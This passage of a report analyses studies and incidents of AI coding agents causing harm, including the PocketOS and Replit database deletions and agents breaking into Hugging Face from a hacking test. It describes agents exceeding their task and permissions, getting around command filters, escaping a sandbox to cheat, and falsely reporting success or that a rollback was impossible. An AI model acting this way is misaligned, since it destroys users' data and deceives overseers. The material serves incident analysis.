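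|---|---|
| What did the agent do to the files? | Overwrote or otherwise wrote to them 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognised the damage and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, attack designed to stay hidden 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

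About a quarter of the 207 reports are demonstrations of attacks, so these figures don't describe ordinary work alone. Attackers often want passwords and keys, so the share of leaks would probably be lower without the demonstrations.

In one report, a coding agent destroyed 110 legal documents stored in Apple's iCloud, which can keep a document online and leave only a placeholder on the user's computer. The agent copied the placeholders, which contained no data, and then deleted the originals. Copying an empty file is a normal operation, so there was no obvious error. To catch the problem, the agent would have had to compare the copies with the originals before deleting anything.

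The 68% of agents that carried on may often have had no sign of the damage. A shell command can start other programs that change many files without listing those files in its output. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that shows the agent what each command changed and lets it restore an earlier state. Agents using it detected and reversed the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects. This was a small test of the researchers' own system, but it suggests that better information can help agents notice their mistakes.

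Protective rules often failed because they covered only some of the ways to reach a file. In 77 of the 290 reports, the agent software restricted its own file tools but not shell commands, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool could still delete it from the shell. In 55 reports, the agent got around an existing rule, sometimes by using a Python program to delete files when a filter blocked the usual command. Matching particular words in a command isn't a reliable way to predict what it will do.

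Human approval failed too. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had allowed actions to go ahead automatically, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The percentages for noticing and recovery are particularly hard to generalise. People who never discover that a file is missing cannot report it, so the 83% who noticed at once may be far from typical. People who restore a file quickly have little reason to post about it, so the 40% figure for users who could not fully recover their files is probably too high for file damage overall. Users may also have nothing to complain about when the agent notices its mistake and restores the file.

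### Complaints compared with everyday use

Al Hasan and Biswas left out six agent frameworks because interface bugs, local setup errors and API problems dominated their issue trackers. This makes sense in a study of harmful behaviour by models, but it excludes many of the ordinary failures that Li and colleagues found on GitHub. Later filtering also removed bugs without practical impact, so a high average severity is partly a result of these choices.

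The team scored 326 failures as high or critical, which is 60% of the 547 confirmed failures and 2% of the 16,586 issues. Neither percentage is a failure rate, because the total amount of agent use is unknown and the issues include feature requests and other posts that don't describe a failure.

Reporting habits alone could produce a figure like 60%. Suppose agents cause 10,000 failures, of which 100 are severe. If users report 30% of the severe failures and 0.2% of the others, the tracker receives 30 severe reports and about 20 less severe ones. Severe failures make up 60% of the reports but only 1% of all failures. These numbers are invented, and adjusting the actual figure for uneven reporting would require knowing the real reporting rates.

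The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. Bug fixing and setup together account for more than 65% of the 547 failures, but developers may use agents more for these tasks than for others. Al Hasan and Biswas argue that heavier use doesn't fully explain the pattern, because 65.1% of the bug-fixing failures and 68.4% of the setup failures were high or critical, compared with less than half of those in optimisation and documentation. Changing a live system is plausibly riskier than describing it. But these percentages are based only on complaints, and the researchers acknowledge elsewhere that they can't estimate the chance of failure for each task. The data do show that serious damage occurs during routine repairs and setup, which is enough reason to test those tasks carefully.

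Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. The number of labels the team assigned to each month's complaints rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July and stayed near or above that level. This may be because agents became more dangerous or only because more people used them.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by starting from sessions, 20,574 of them, from 1,639 code repositories whose developers had made their logs public. A language model searched these for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of the episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

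The agent violated an explicit constraint in 38% of the 16,118 episodes and reported its own work inaccurately in 23%, so unauthorised changes and false claims of completion are not just artefacts of angry posts on GitHub. These figures are better evidence of that than the agreement between the two studies of complaints, which both draw heavily on GitHub issues about Claude Code and may include some of the same events.

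In 90.5% of the episodes, the mistake only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and in 8.4% it caused damage that was easy to reverse. Damage that was hard to reverse occurred in 11 episodes (0.07%), or about one for every 1,900 sessions.

The two severity scales don't match, since several hours of lost work can count as "effort" in one study and as serious harm in the other. The figure of 11 is also rough, because the language model's severity labels agreed with the experts' in only 64% of a sample of 100. These problems may explain part of the gap between 0.07% and 60%, but much of it probably comes from who files a complaint and which complaints the researchers kept.

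Even the session logs don't give a general rate of harm, because they come from developers who chose to publish them, and many of these developers were watching closely enough to stop a mistake before it spread. Agents that run unattended may do more damage. The rate of unauthorised actions can also depend on the instructions. In a controlled test in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never went beyond its task when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement.

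False claims are hard to count even in a test, because someone has to check each claim against what the agent did. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested eight models, but most of the models' claims to have verified their work remained unaudited or unresolved, so the paper gives no overall rate of false claims. Session logs also miss harm that appears after the conversation ends. The log of the Azure session would have shown a completed task, because the bill came six months later.

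## What operators' own records show about failures that raise no alarm

The person who runs an agent is usually still there when the effects of a failure appear, so an operator's records can cover harm that a session log leaves out. They can also contain two details that bug reports and complaints seldom include. The detection delay is the time between the start of a failure and when somebody notices it. The discovery channel is whatever revealed the failure, such as an alarm, an audit or a customer's phone call. If a shop's refunds stop going through on Sunday night and a clerk notices on Wednesday morning, the delay is about two and a half days and the channel is the clerk.

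Few operators publish records like these. One independent researcher has done so in detail, Microsoft engineers have published statistics about their cloud services, and AI companies sometimes explain why a product got worse.

### One assistant and its 22 incidents

Wei Wu, an independent researcher, operates a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as reading notes and research papers and sending digests to a person. The system had 4,286 unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code) and 827 governance checks, which test for violations of the operator's own rules.

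*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) follows up a study published in June 2026 that covered eight weeks of the system's operation. The June study documents 22 incidents in which no usable warning reached a person and sorts them into five classes by how they came about.

Environment quirks occur when code that worked on the development machine behaves differently in production. One of them stopped a watchdog, a program that checks whether other programs are running. The watchdog stayed down for seven days because nothing was checking it.

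The second class consists of wrong design assumptions. One program split the model's reply by line number, expecting three lines for each item. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field shifted by one place, and users received messages with a separator where the title should have been.

In the third class, an error occurs but is dropped before a person sees it. A summary of the governance checks counted those that failed but not those that crashed, so it showed every rule as satisfied even though many of the checks had crashed.

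The fourth class, with four incidents, is fabrication. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" behaviour, meaning that the system replaces an error with plausible false output.

Operational omissions are the largest class, with eight incidents. In one, a daily analysis job was finished and tested, but nobody added it to the schedule, so it never ran and left no error in the log. Three of the other four classes together account for ten incidents.

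The June study describes fabrication as the most dangerous class of failure, which seems right for anyone who acts on what the assistant writes. But it was not the most common class, and most of the failures involved no fabrication.

### From a malformed character to a false digest

Every night, one of the jobs looks for connections among about 290 notes. It sends the notes to a model in batches, stores the replies in a cache, and asks a model to combine them into a digest.

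One night, the program crashed while writing a request because text copied from the web contained a malformed character. It sent only part of the request, and the software in front of the model rejected the fragment with a standard error for garbled data, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", so up to this point the failure was ordinary and visible.

The script then printed the error to standard output, where its results normally went. The program that had called the script saved everything printed there as the model's reply, so the cache filled with error messages. The same mistake in an MCP server breaks the connection, but here the messages went to a language model, which can produce an answer from almost any text. Asked to find themes in the error codes, it wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent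 this to the user as a routine digest.

The operator made several repairs, including removing malformed characters and warning the model not to treat error messages as news. The most important repair was adding one redirection symbol, which sent diagnostic messages to the error channel instead of into the data.

In another incident, the system had saved an alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model answered as if asked to deal with the alert, and told the user to grant a scheduling program access to the whole disk.

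According to the June study, fabrication is unique to systems built on language models, but one of its four cases doesn't fit this well. A weekly review job got no reply from its model, so a simple filter that used no model filled the report with leftover headings. The program recorded in the status file that a model had written the review, as it did every time. The result looked like a review for weeks.

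There is some outside evidence that agents produce convincing reports of work they haven't done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined tests in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where the database shows whether the agent did the job. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures were false claims of success. Language models asked to spot these claims scored 0.54, little better than the 0.5 expected from chance. Many of the agents had read data, changed nothing and declared the task complete. These results support the general worry about plausible output, but not the particular chain of events in the digest case, because these agents failed without a stray error message.

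### Triggers, amplifiers and concealers

The June study divides nearly every incident into a trigger (the event that starts the trouble), an amplifier (the design flaw that lets it spread) and a concealer (whatever hides it). In the digest case, the trigger was the malformed character, the amplifier was the practice of saving error messages as data, and the concealer was the digest's fluent prose. In other incidents, the concealer was a status file that recorded "ok" regardless of what had happened, or a filter that held back alerts during quiet hours.

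The shop's double refund fits the same description. A lost confirmation triggers a retry, the retry issues a second refund because it has no stable key, and the log hides the mistake by listing both refunds as successful.

The argument for this division is that nobody can list every possible trigger, because new malformed characters will always turn up on the web. Amplifiers and concealers are limited in number, and they belong to the operator, who can change them. Deleting the bad character would have fixed that night's digest, but the next error message could still have got through.

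In one case, a script was missing an import, the line of code that loads a component the script needs, and someone fixed it. Two days later, an automatic editing tool left the same import out of eight other scripts. A safeguard meant to keep jobs running despite errors then skipped the new checks in all eight, and every test still passed.

According to the June study, every failure that recurred had received a fix that addressed only its trigger. No failure was recorded as recurring after the operator turned its lesson into an automatic check across the whole codebase. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the people who classified the fixes already knew which ones had failed, and some of the checks had existed for only a few weeks. Still, the three-part division gives an operator something specific to look for after an incident, and it takes little effort to use.

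### How long the silence lasted

The June study puts the length of the silences at between 13 hours and 60 days.

The 13-hour silence began when the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated the file as a place for notes, but the rest of the system used it as a control file, and any text in it prompted the model to reply with a short code if nothing needed attention. Another component removed that code from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies even though each component worked as designed.

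In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive were failing silently with a permission error. The operator ruled out six explanations, including a faulty disk connection and wrong file ownership, before finding in the system log that macOS was denying disk access to programs started by the scheduler. The same restriction had blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the operator's software recorded the empty results as normal.

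How long a fault went unnoticed depended more on where it was than on how complicated it was. Bugs in the code tended to show up at the next test or run. The faults that went unnoticed for a long time involved permissions, scheduling and the monitoring itself, which the tests didn't cover.

People found roughly 70% of the silent failures by reading the output as a user would and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had never arrived. Unit tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test catches at once is by definition not silent and never enters the collection. The 70% figure therefore covers only failures that got past the tests, and it can't show that reading the output is better than testing.

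The operator reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the governance checks in place at the time would have prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks didn't cover that kind of problem. The guards added after each incident would at least partly block 13 of the 15 (87%) if they happened again.

The list left out any incident that the checks had stopped, so a score near 0% was almost guaranteed. The 87% is biased upward because the operator designed the guards knowing the incident, so it measures protection against the same problem returning. A guard may also do nothing. In this system, 67 checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. The operator discovered them only after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which did not flag the violation.

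All these figures come from one system with one human operator, who set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output. A less attentive operator might have found fewer failures or found them later. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped build the system, write the postmortems and draft the paper. The operator and Claude classified the incidents, and no independent coder checked their labels. The postmortems and code are public, so others can check at least some of the claims.

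Failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study are missing too. A study that lasts a few months can't record a six-month delay in detection, so the true delays are probably longer than the recorded ones.

### A program that reads the output

Since a person reading the output had found most of the failures, Wu tried to automate the reading. The program first applies five fixed rules, one of which looks for error codes in text meant for users. If a rule finds a match, a language model examines the text and must quote the suspicious passage word for word. The program discards any quotation that isn't in the original, so that made-up quotations don't count as evidence.

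By then the collection had grown to 24 labelled incidents. Only three had left false text where the program would look, and five more had partly done so. The other 16 had left no text for it to read, and getting better at judging text would not help with a backup that fails or a job that never starts.

In a test using only its fixed rules, the program caught all six examples of known problems and raised no false alarms on four sound documents, but it missed all four examples of new kinds of fabrication, such as an invented conference acceptance. The samples are tiny, and the rules were written from the same incidents that supplied the six known cases. The test left out the language model, so how well that part works is unknown.

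The live trial provided even less evidence. On its first run, the program misclassified repeated star ratings as filler text. After a repair, it ran for 26 days in trial mode and then for 12 recorded days with its alerts switched on, and raised none. Wu followed reporting rules set before the trial and reported the share of correct alerts as undefined. Reporting "no false alarms" would have been true but uninformative, because there were no alerts. Nobody found a relevant failure that the program missed during those 12 days, so there may have been none to detect.

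Wu also lists ten silent failures of the monitoring program itself. Its tests wrote invented failure records into the live history for about two months. It also once read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete document and reported that the document had been cut off. At least four of the ten were faults found before they caused a failure, so the count is not quite comparable with the 22 incidents. Still, the list is a good reason to test a monitoring program as carefully as the agent it monitors.

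### Incidents in the services behind agents

Most agents reach their model through a cloud service, and a problem there can stop many agents at once or change what they produce. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services, using records from June 2020 to February 2024.

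| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, as opposed to monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in an undisclosed unit | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The "people" here include Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers. Even so, the gap is large, and the monitors for AI services missed more real problems and raised more false alarms than those for other services. Chen and colleagues note that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors had been adapted from those for other kinds of service. The gap may have narrowed since early 2024.

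The researchers also examined a smaller set of severe incidents by hand. In 14.5% of these, the service returned an answer without reporting an error, but the answer was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. A faulty graphics processor can make a model produce gibberish. Users often have to report such cases because ordinary monitors count failed requests, and these requests succeed.

Infrastructure accounted for 27.2% of the severe incidents, configuration for 24.5% and bugs in the code for 21.5%. Engineers changed the code in only 7.6% of cases, since going back to an earlier version or adjusting a setting is quicker.

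Other Microsoft engineers studied 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs AI models for customers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and K. Wu, 2025) attributes 94 of them (60%) to failures in the software that runs the model, mostly requests that timed out or machines that ran short of capacity. Automatic monitors detected 115 of the 156 (74%) before a customer reported them.

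That is a much better record than the one Wei Wu's assistant had, but the failures were of a different kind. The study's counts by error code add up to all 156 incidents, so every incident produced an error that a machine could recognise. The study is informative about outages but provides very little evidence about silent failures, because a model that returned fluent nonsense with a success code would not appear unless something further along broke.

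The monitors missed 41 incidents even though the failures produced error codes. One reason was low traffic, since a service with few requests may not produce enough errors to set off an alarm. This could matter to a small deployer of an agent, who may be the only customer to notice the failure.

In April, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours from their start to bring under control. In May, a quarter took more than about 49 hours. In nearly half of all cases (75 of 156), the engineers only watched the problem, often because it went away by itself.

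Monitors missed 38% of incidents in the earlier study and 26% in the later one, but this difference is not evidence of a trend, because the studies cover different services and levels of severity. The later study may also contain almost none of the incidents that are hardest for monitors to detect.

### When the model or the coding agent gets worse

A gradual loss of quality is harder to recognise than an outage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when the company's software sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how the company distributed traffic made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong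 servers.

The bug was hard to see at first because it affected so few requests. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being sent to a wrong server, a user who sent 20 requests would have about a 15% chance of being affected. At a 16% chance per request, that rises to about 97%. The actual requests were not independent, because once a user had reached a wrong server, later requests in the conversation tended to go there too. A few people therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted one another.

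Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

An earlier workaround had hidden another of the three bugs for about eight months. The engineers had added it in December 2024 because a fault sometimes made the model drop its most likely next word. In August 2025, they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault in the same process.

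Something similar happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives dates for three changes. On 4 March, the company made the model reason less by default so that it would respond faster. On 26 March, it introduced the bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model's code worse.

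The first was a deliberate choice that many users disliked, and whether it was a failure is debatable. The second was hard to reproduce inside the company because of two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most sessions. The third had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says users' reports made it possible to find and fix the problems.

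*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports that public complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had increased although the company's own use and main product measurements showed no immediate sign of a decline. The team investigated and found several smaller causes but no single large one. These included older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. The team also found that when an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and tried to recreate it, which is risky if something interrupts the agent between the two steps.

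According to a Codex user, John Zachary Fitch, the investigation missed at least one problem. A security change released on 1 October 2025 removed settings that tell programs where to find the components they need. Programs started by Codex often found a different component and ran far more slowly instead of crashing. The fault was still in place when the team published its findings on 31 October. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and the developers accepted a fix the next day.

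| Product | What changed | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude | Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Codex | Programs lost the settings for finding components | 1 October 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 100 |
| Claude Code | The model reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
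| Claude Code | Earlier reasoning disappeared | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code | An instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

These figures are times to repair, which include the detection delay but don't show how long it was. The companies usually give an exact date for the change that caused a problem but only a rough one, such as "early August", for when users first noticed it. A more exact date may not exist, because a complaint counts as a discovery only once somebody believes it.

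Users noticed the problem first in all of these episodes. They may not find most problems, though, because a company has little reason to publish a postmortem about a bug it caught before its customers did.

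## How single incidents are reported: company, victim and press accounts

When an agent destroys something valuable, the public often hears about it first from the person who lost it. The victim posts an account on social media, the companies behind the products reply, and news sites write stories based on both accounts. Sometimes one of the parties later publishes a postmortem.

The victim, the vendor and reporters each know a different part of what happened. The victim knows what the agent was supposed to do, what access it had and how the loss affected the business, but may not know what the vendor can restore. The vendor has the server logs and the backups. Reporters can question both sides but seldom see the agent's trace, and they publish their first stories while the facts are still changing.

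Victims, vendors and news sites also have different interests. Victims want their data back, may want compensation, and have little reason to dwell on their own mistakes. Vendors want to keep their customers and may have a new safety feature to sell. News sites want readers, and a headline about a rogue agent attracts more of them than one about a password with too many permissions.

### The PocketOS deletion

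PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his account on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed an API token to do this, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes.

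One request deleted the production data and the backups stored on the same volume, in nine seconds by Crane's account. The newest backup he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

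Railway published its version, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Tuesday 28 April. Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that the agent used a token it had found, but the two accounts differ on several points that matter for prevention.

| Question | Crane's post | Railway's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the token? | In a file unrelated to the task | On the user's machine |
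| Could the token have had less access? | No, every token has full access | Yes, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Why did the deletion happen at once? | The API asked for no confirmation | An older part of the API lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay |
| What happened to the backups? | They went with the volume | They looked unavailable, and Railway had other copies offsite |
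| What came back? | A three-month-old backup | All the data |

Crane seems to have been wrong about the tokens. Railway lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and says a project token can be limited to one environment. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have stopped the agent from deleting a production volume. Crane also complained that he couldn't restrict a token to particular operations, such as changing domains, and Railway doesn't describe a way to do that for any of the three types.

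Crane had a better case about the backups. He quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". In a later thread on Railway's support forum, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a reply describes work to separate backups from volumes so that a deletion cannot remove both. PocketOS got its data back because Railway also kept disaster copies that Crane didn't know about.

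Railway's statement is partly an advertisement. Abdelwahab writes that the company has always wanted every action to be reversible, although deletions through the API could not be reversed until that week. He also recommends Railway's own connection service for agents because, he says, its fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. A fixed list limits what an agent can do, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target.

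### Two days or thirty minutes

Crane posted on Sunday 26 April that the data was back. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, an ABC News story, Leib (2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes from when they made contact. In his first post, however, Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quotes Cooper's reply, though later in the same post he complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. The recovery therefore took half an hour measured from the contact both men describe, or about two days measured from Crane's first alert, and a deployer planning for an outage should use the longer figure.

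The press accounts differ on smaller points. Leib calls Sunday the day after the incident, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April, which was a Friday. The ABC story also describes Cursor as Railway's product, though they are separate companies, and credits Cursor with safeguards that Railway introduced. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says Crane was monitoring the agent and could do nothing when it deleted the data, but Crane doesn't say in his post that he was watching.

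Early accounts of an incident can persist in public databases. The machine-written summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes "a 30-hour outage" and "significant data loss". Thirty hours was roughly the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post, and the lost data was recovered. The AI Incident Database, another public collection, mentions the recovery in its entry.

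Readers also disagreed about blame. The technology writer John Gruber had little sympathy for Crane, arguing that anyone who lets a coding agent near a production database accepts the risk (Gruber, 2026). In his post, Crane lists the failings of Cursor and Railway at length but says much less about why the agent could access a powerful token, or why he had no recent backup elsewhere. By then he had contacted lawyers, another reason to be careful about admitting fault.

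Other victims have been more willing to share the blame. Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of a course website when he used Claude Code to update the site. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to confuse real systems with ones that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and carry out the changes. That admission is useful to other deployers because it identifies a step where a person could have intervened.

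Cursor and Anthropic, the companies best placed to explain the agent's behaviour, said the least. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). After most of the news stories had come out, Crane showed the project rules, the token and the log of the agent's session to ServiceNow, a business software company, in an interview described in its *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*.

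### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, that it had not checked, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as a confession, "on the record, in writing". Several headlines also called it a confession.

A model writes an answer like this the way it writes any other text, by generating a likely continuation of the conversation. It has no stored list of its reasons to look up. The question also implies that something went wrong, so an apology is a likely answer. Given the same conversation, a different model that had never touched the database could write much the same apology.

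Parts of the confession can be checked, and the agent's claim to have violated every principle looks exaggerated. The agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands, such as those that overwrite saved versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume through Railway's API went against the purpose of this rule, but it didn't break the rule as written because it is not a git command.

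The statement about guessing is harder to test. The agent may have assumed that the volume belonged only to staging, or it may have produced the delete request without reasoning about which environment the volume served. Clearer labels in Railway's API might help in the first case, while the second calls for a block that does not depend on the agent noticing anything. A remark about staging in the session log from before the deletion would be some evidence for the first explanation, but an apology written afterwards is very weak evidence for either.

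Some journalists questioned the chatbot's account. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* argues that a chatbot can't confess to anything and that nobody should expect it to assign fault accurately. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warned readers that some of the details came from the chatbot. The confession is still useful as a list of claims to check against the log.

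### Replit and the rollback that worked

An agent's account of its own actions can make matters worse. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit, whose platform lets people build and run software. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The agent then wrote that it had panicked and destroyed months of work.

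The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database to an earlier state. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The confirmation is good evidence that the deletion happened, since companies rarely invent failures of their own products, but it is not evidence that the agent "panicked". The paper examines another reported cause, that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. Separate databases would have protected the live data from that work, whatever the agent's reasons were.

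### A television season and two explanations

In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge* lost its finished edit a few weeks before broadcast. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that someone had given an AI agent access to the production server and that the agent had deleted the season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

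The same article reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. That finding contradicts the article's headline, and someone who read only the headline would not know about it.

TV4's explanation doesn't settle the cause either, because a broadcaster has its reputation to protect and "the human factor" is vague. It might mean that a person deleted the files, or that a person gave software too much access. The accounts agree much more on the damage. A backup system had failed, so the producers had to cut the season again from the raw footage, which survived. The case gives deployers a reason to test their backups, but they can learn almost nothing about agents from it until someone publishes a record of the deletion.

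### Checking 253 records against their sources

Comparing accounts like this takes time, and few people have done it for more than a handful of cases. The largest systematic check comes from ROGUE-AI, a project by Wang, Alam and colleagues that also rebuilds reported incidents as tests. The team collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Language-model agents then compared each record with the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's postmortem, a vendor's confirmation, a security notice or the victim's own account.

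| Result of the check | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as recorded | 168 | 66% |
| Confirmed after a correction | 76 | 30% |
| Contradicted by the source | 2 | 1% |
| Unconfirmed | 7 | 3% |

Nearly a third of the records needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Two records were contradicted, including the Swedish case. On this evidence, outright false stories about agents are rare, but details are worth checking before relying on them.

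The check has several weaknesses. The records came from the project's own search agents, which may have introduced some of the 76 errors attributed to journalists. Language models also did most of the checking, and a person decided the cases where no agent could confirm a source. The collection also includes many attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products. These are easier to record correctly than accidents because researchers tend to publish the details.

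"Confirmed" means only that a record matches its source, which can be wrong or out of date. A record of PocketOS losing three months of bookings would match Crane's first post. To catch that mistake, the checker would have to look for later accounts as well as detailed ones.

Wang, Alam and colleagues had a second model reclassify 72 incidents of actual harm without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels matched on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases, but on the root cause in only 55. Some of the disagreement may come from the fixed list of causes the models had to choose from, and some from reports that contain little information about causes.

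### The break-in at Hugging Face

One case from July 2026 received a much fuller investigation. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in computer environments that were supposed to be isolated, and some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI determined on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. In August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published reports.

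METR read the agents' messages to one another and the transcripts of their work. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues' summary of the findings, some agents had received an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that one of them had started, and about 700 joined the attack. No person directed them. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had reached internal datasets and service credentials.

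METR also concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked. This too depends on text that models wrote, but the agents wrote it during the event, before anyone asked them to explain themselves. Other agents read the messages and could act on them, so the messages were part of how the break-in developed. Crane's agent wrote its explanation after it had deleted the database, so the explanation can't have contributed to the deletion.

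An outside investigator still depends on the company for access to records like these. The case is also far from an everyday failure, because the agents were taking a hacking test and the victim was a well-known company with the means to investigate. A small business whose agent deletes a customer list can't expect METR to read the transcripts, so the best-documented incidents may be among the least typical.

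### The details a deployer needs

Someone deciding whether to let an agent work near a database needs to know what the agent in an earlier incident was supposed to do, what access it had, and exactly what it did. They also need to know which safeguards were on, how people noticed the failure, and what they could restore. The PocketOS accounts together provide most of this, though no single account does. Crane described the task, the token and the damage to customers, and Railway explained why the deletion took effect immediately and how the company recovered the data.

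Crane writes that Cursor's safeguards failed, and he cites the company's advertised protections against destructive commands. But the rules he shows the agent ignoring are written instructions to the model, and he doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask for approval before it ran a command. This omission is important because other customers can't tell whether an approval control failed, which should worry them, or whether approval was off, in which case they can start by switching it on.

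The accounts of the Swedish case don't establish whether there was an agent or, if there was, what its job was. In the Replit case, a deployer can learn about the freeze, the shared database and the successful rollback, but the widely quoted remarks about panic don't help in choosing a safeguard.

Most single-incident accounts also omit how many chances agents had to fail. Crane doesn't say how many tasks his agent had completed safely before April, and he can't know how many other companies' agents had found a powerful token and didn't use it. The Hugging Face case comes closer, because OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents and about 700 joined the attack. But dividing 700 by the total would give a misleading failure rate, because the agents influenced one another and the attack was a single event.

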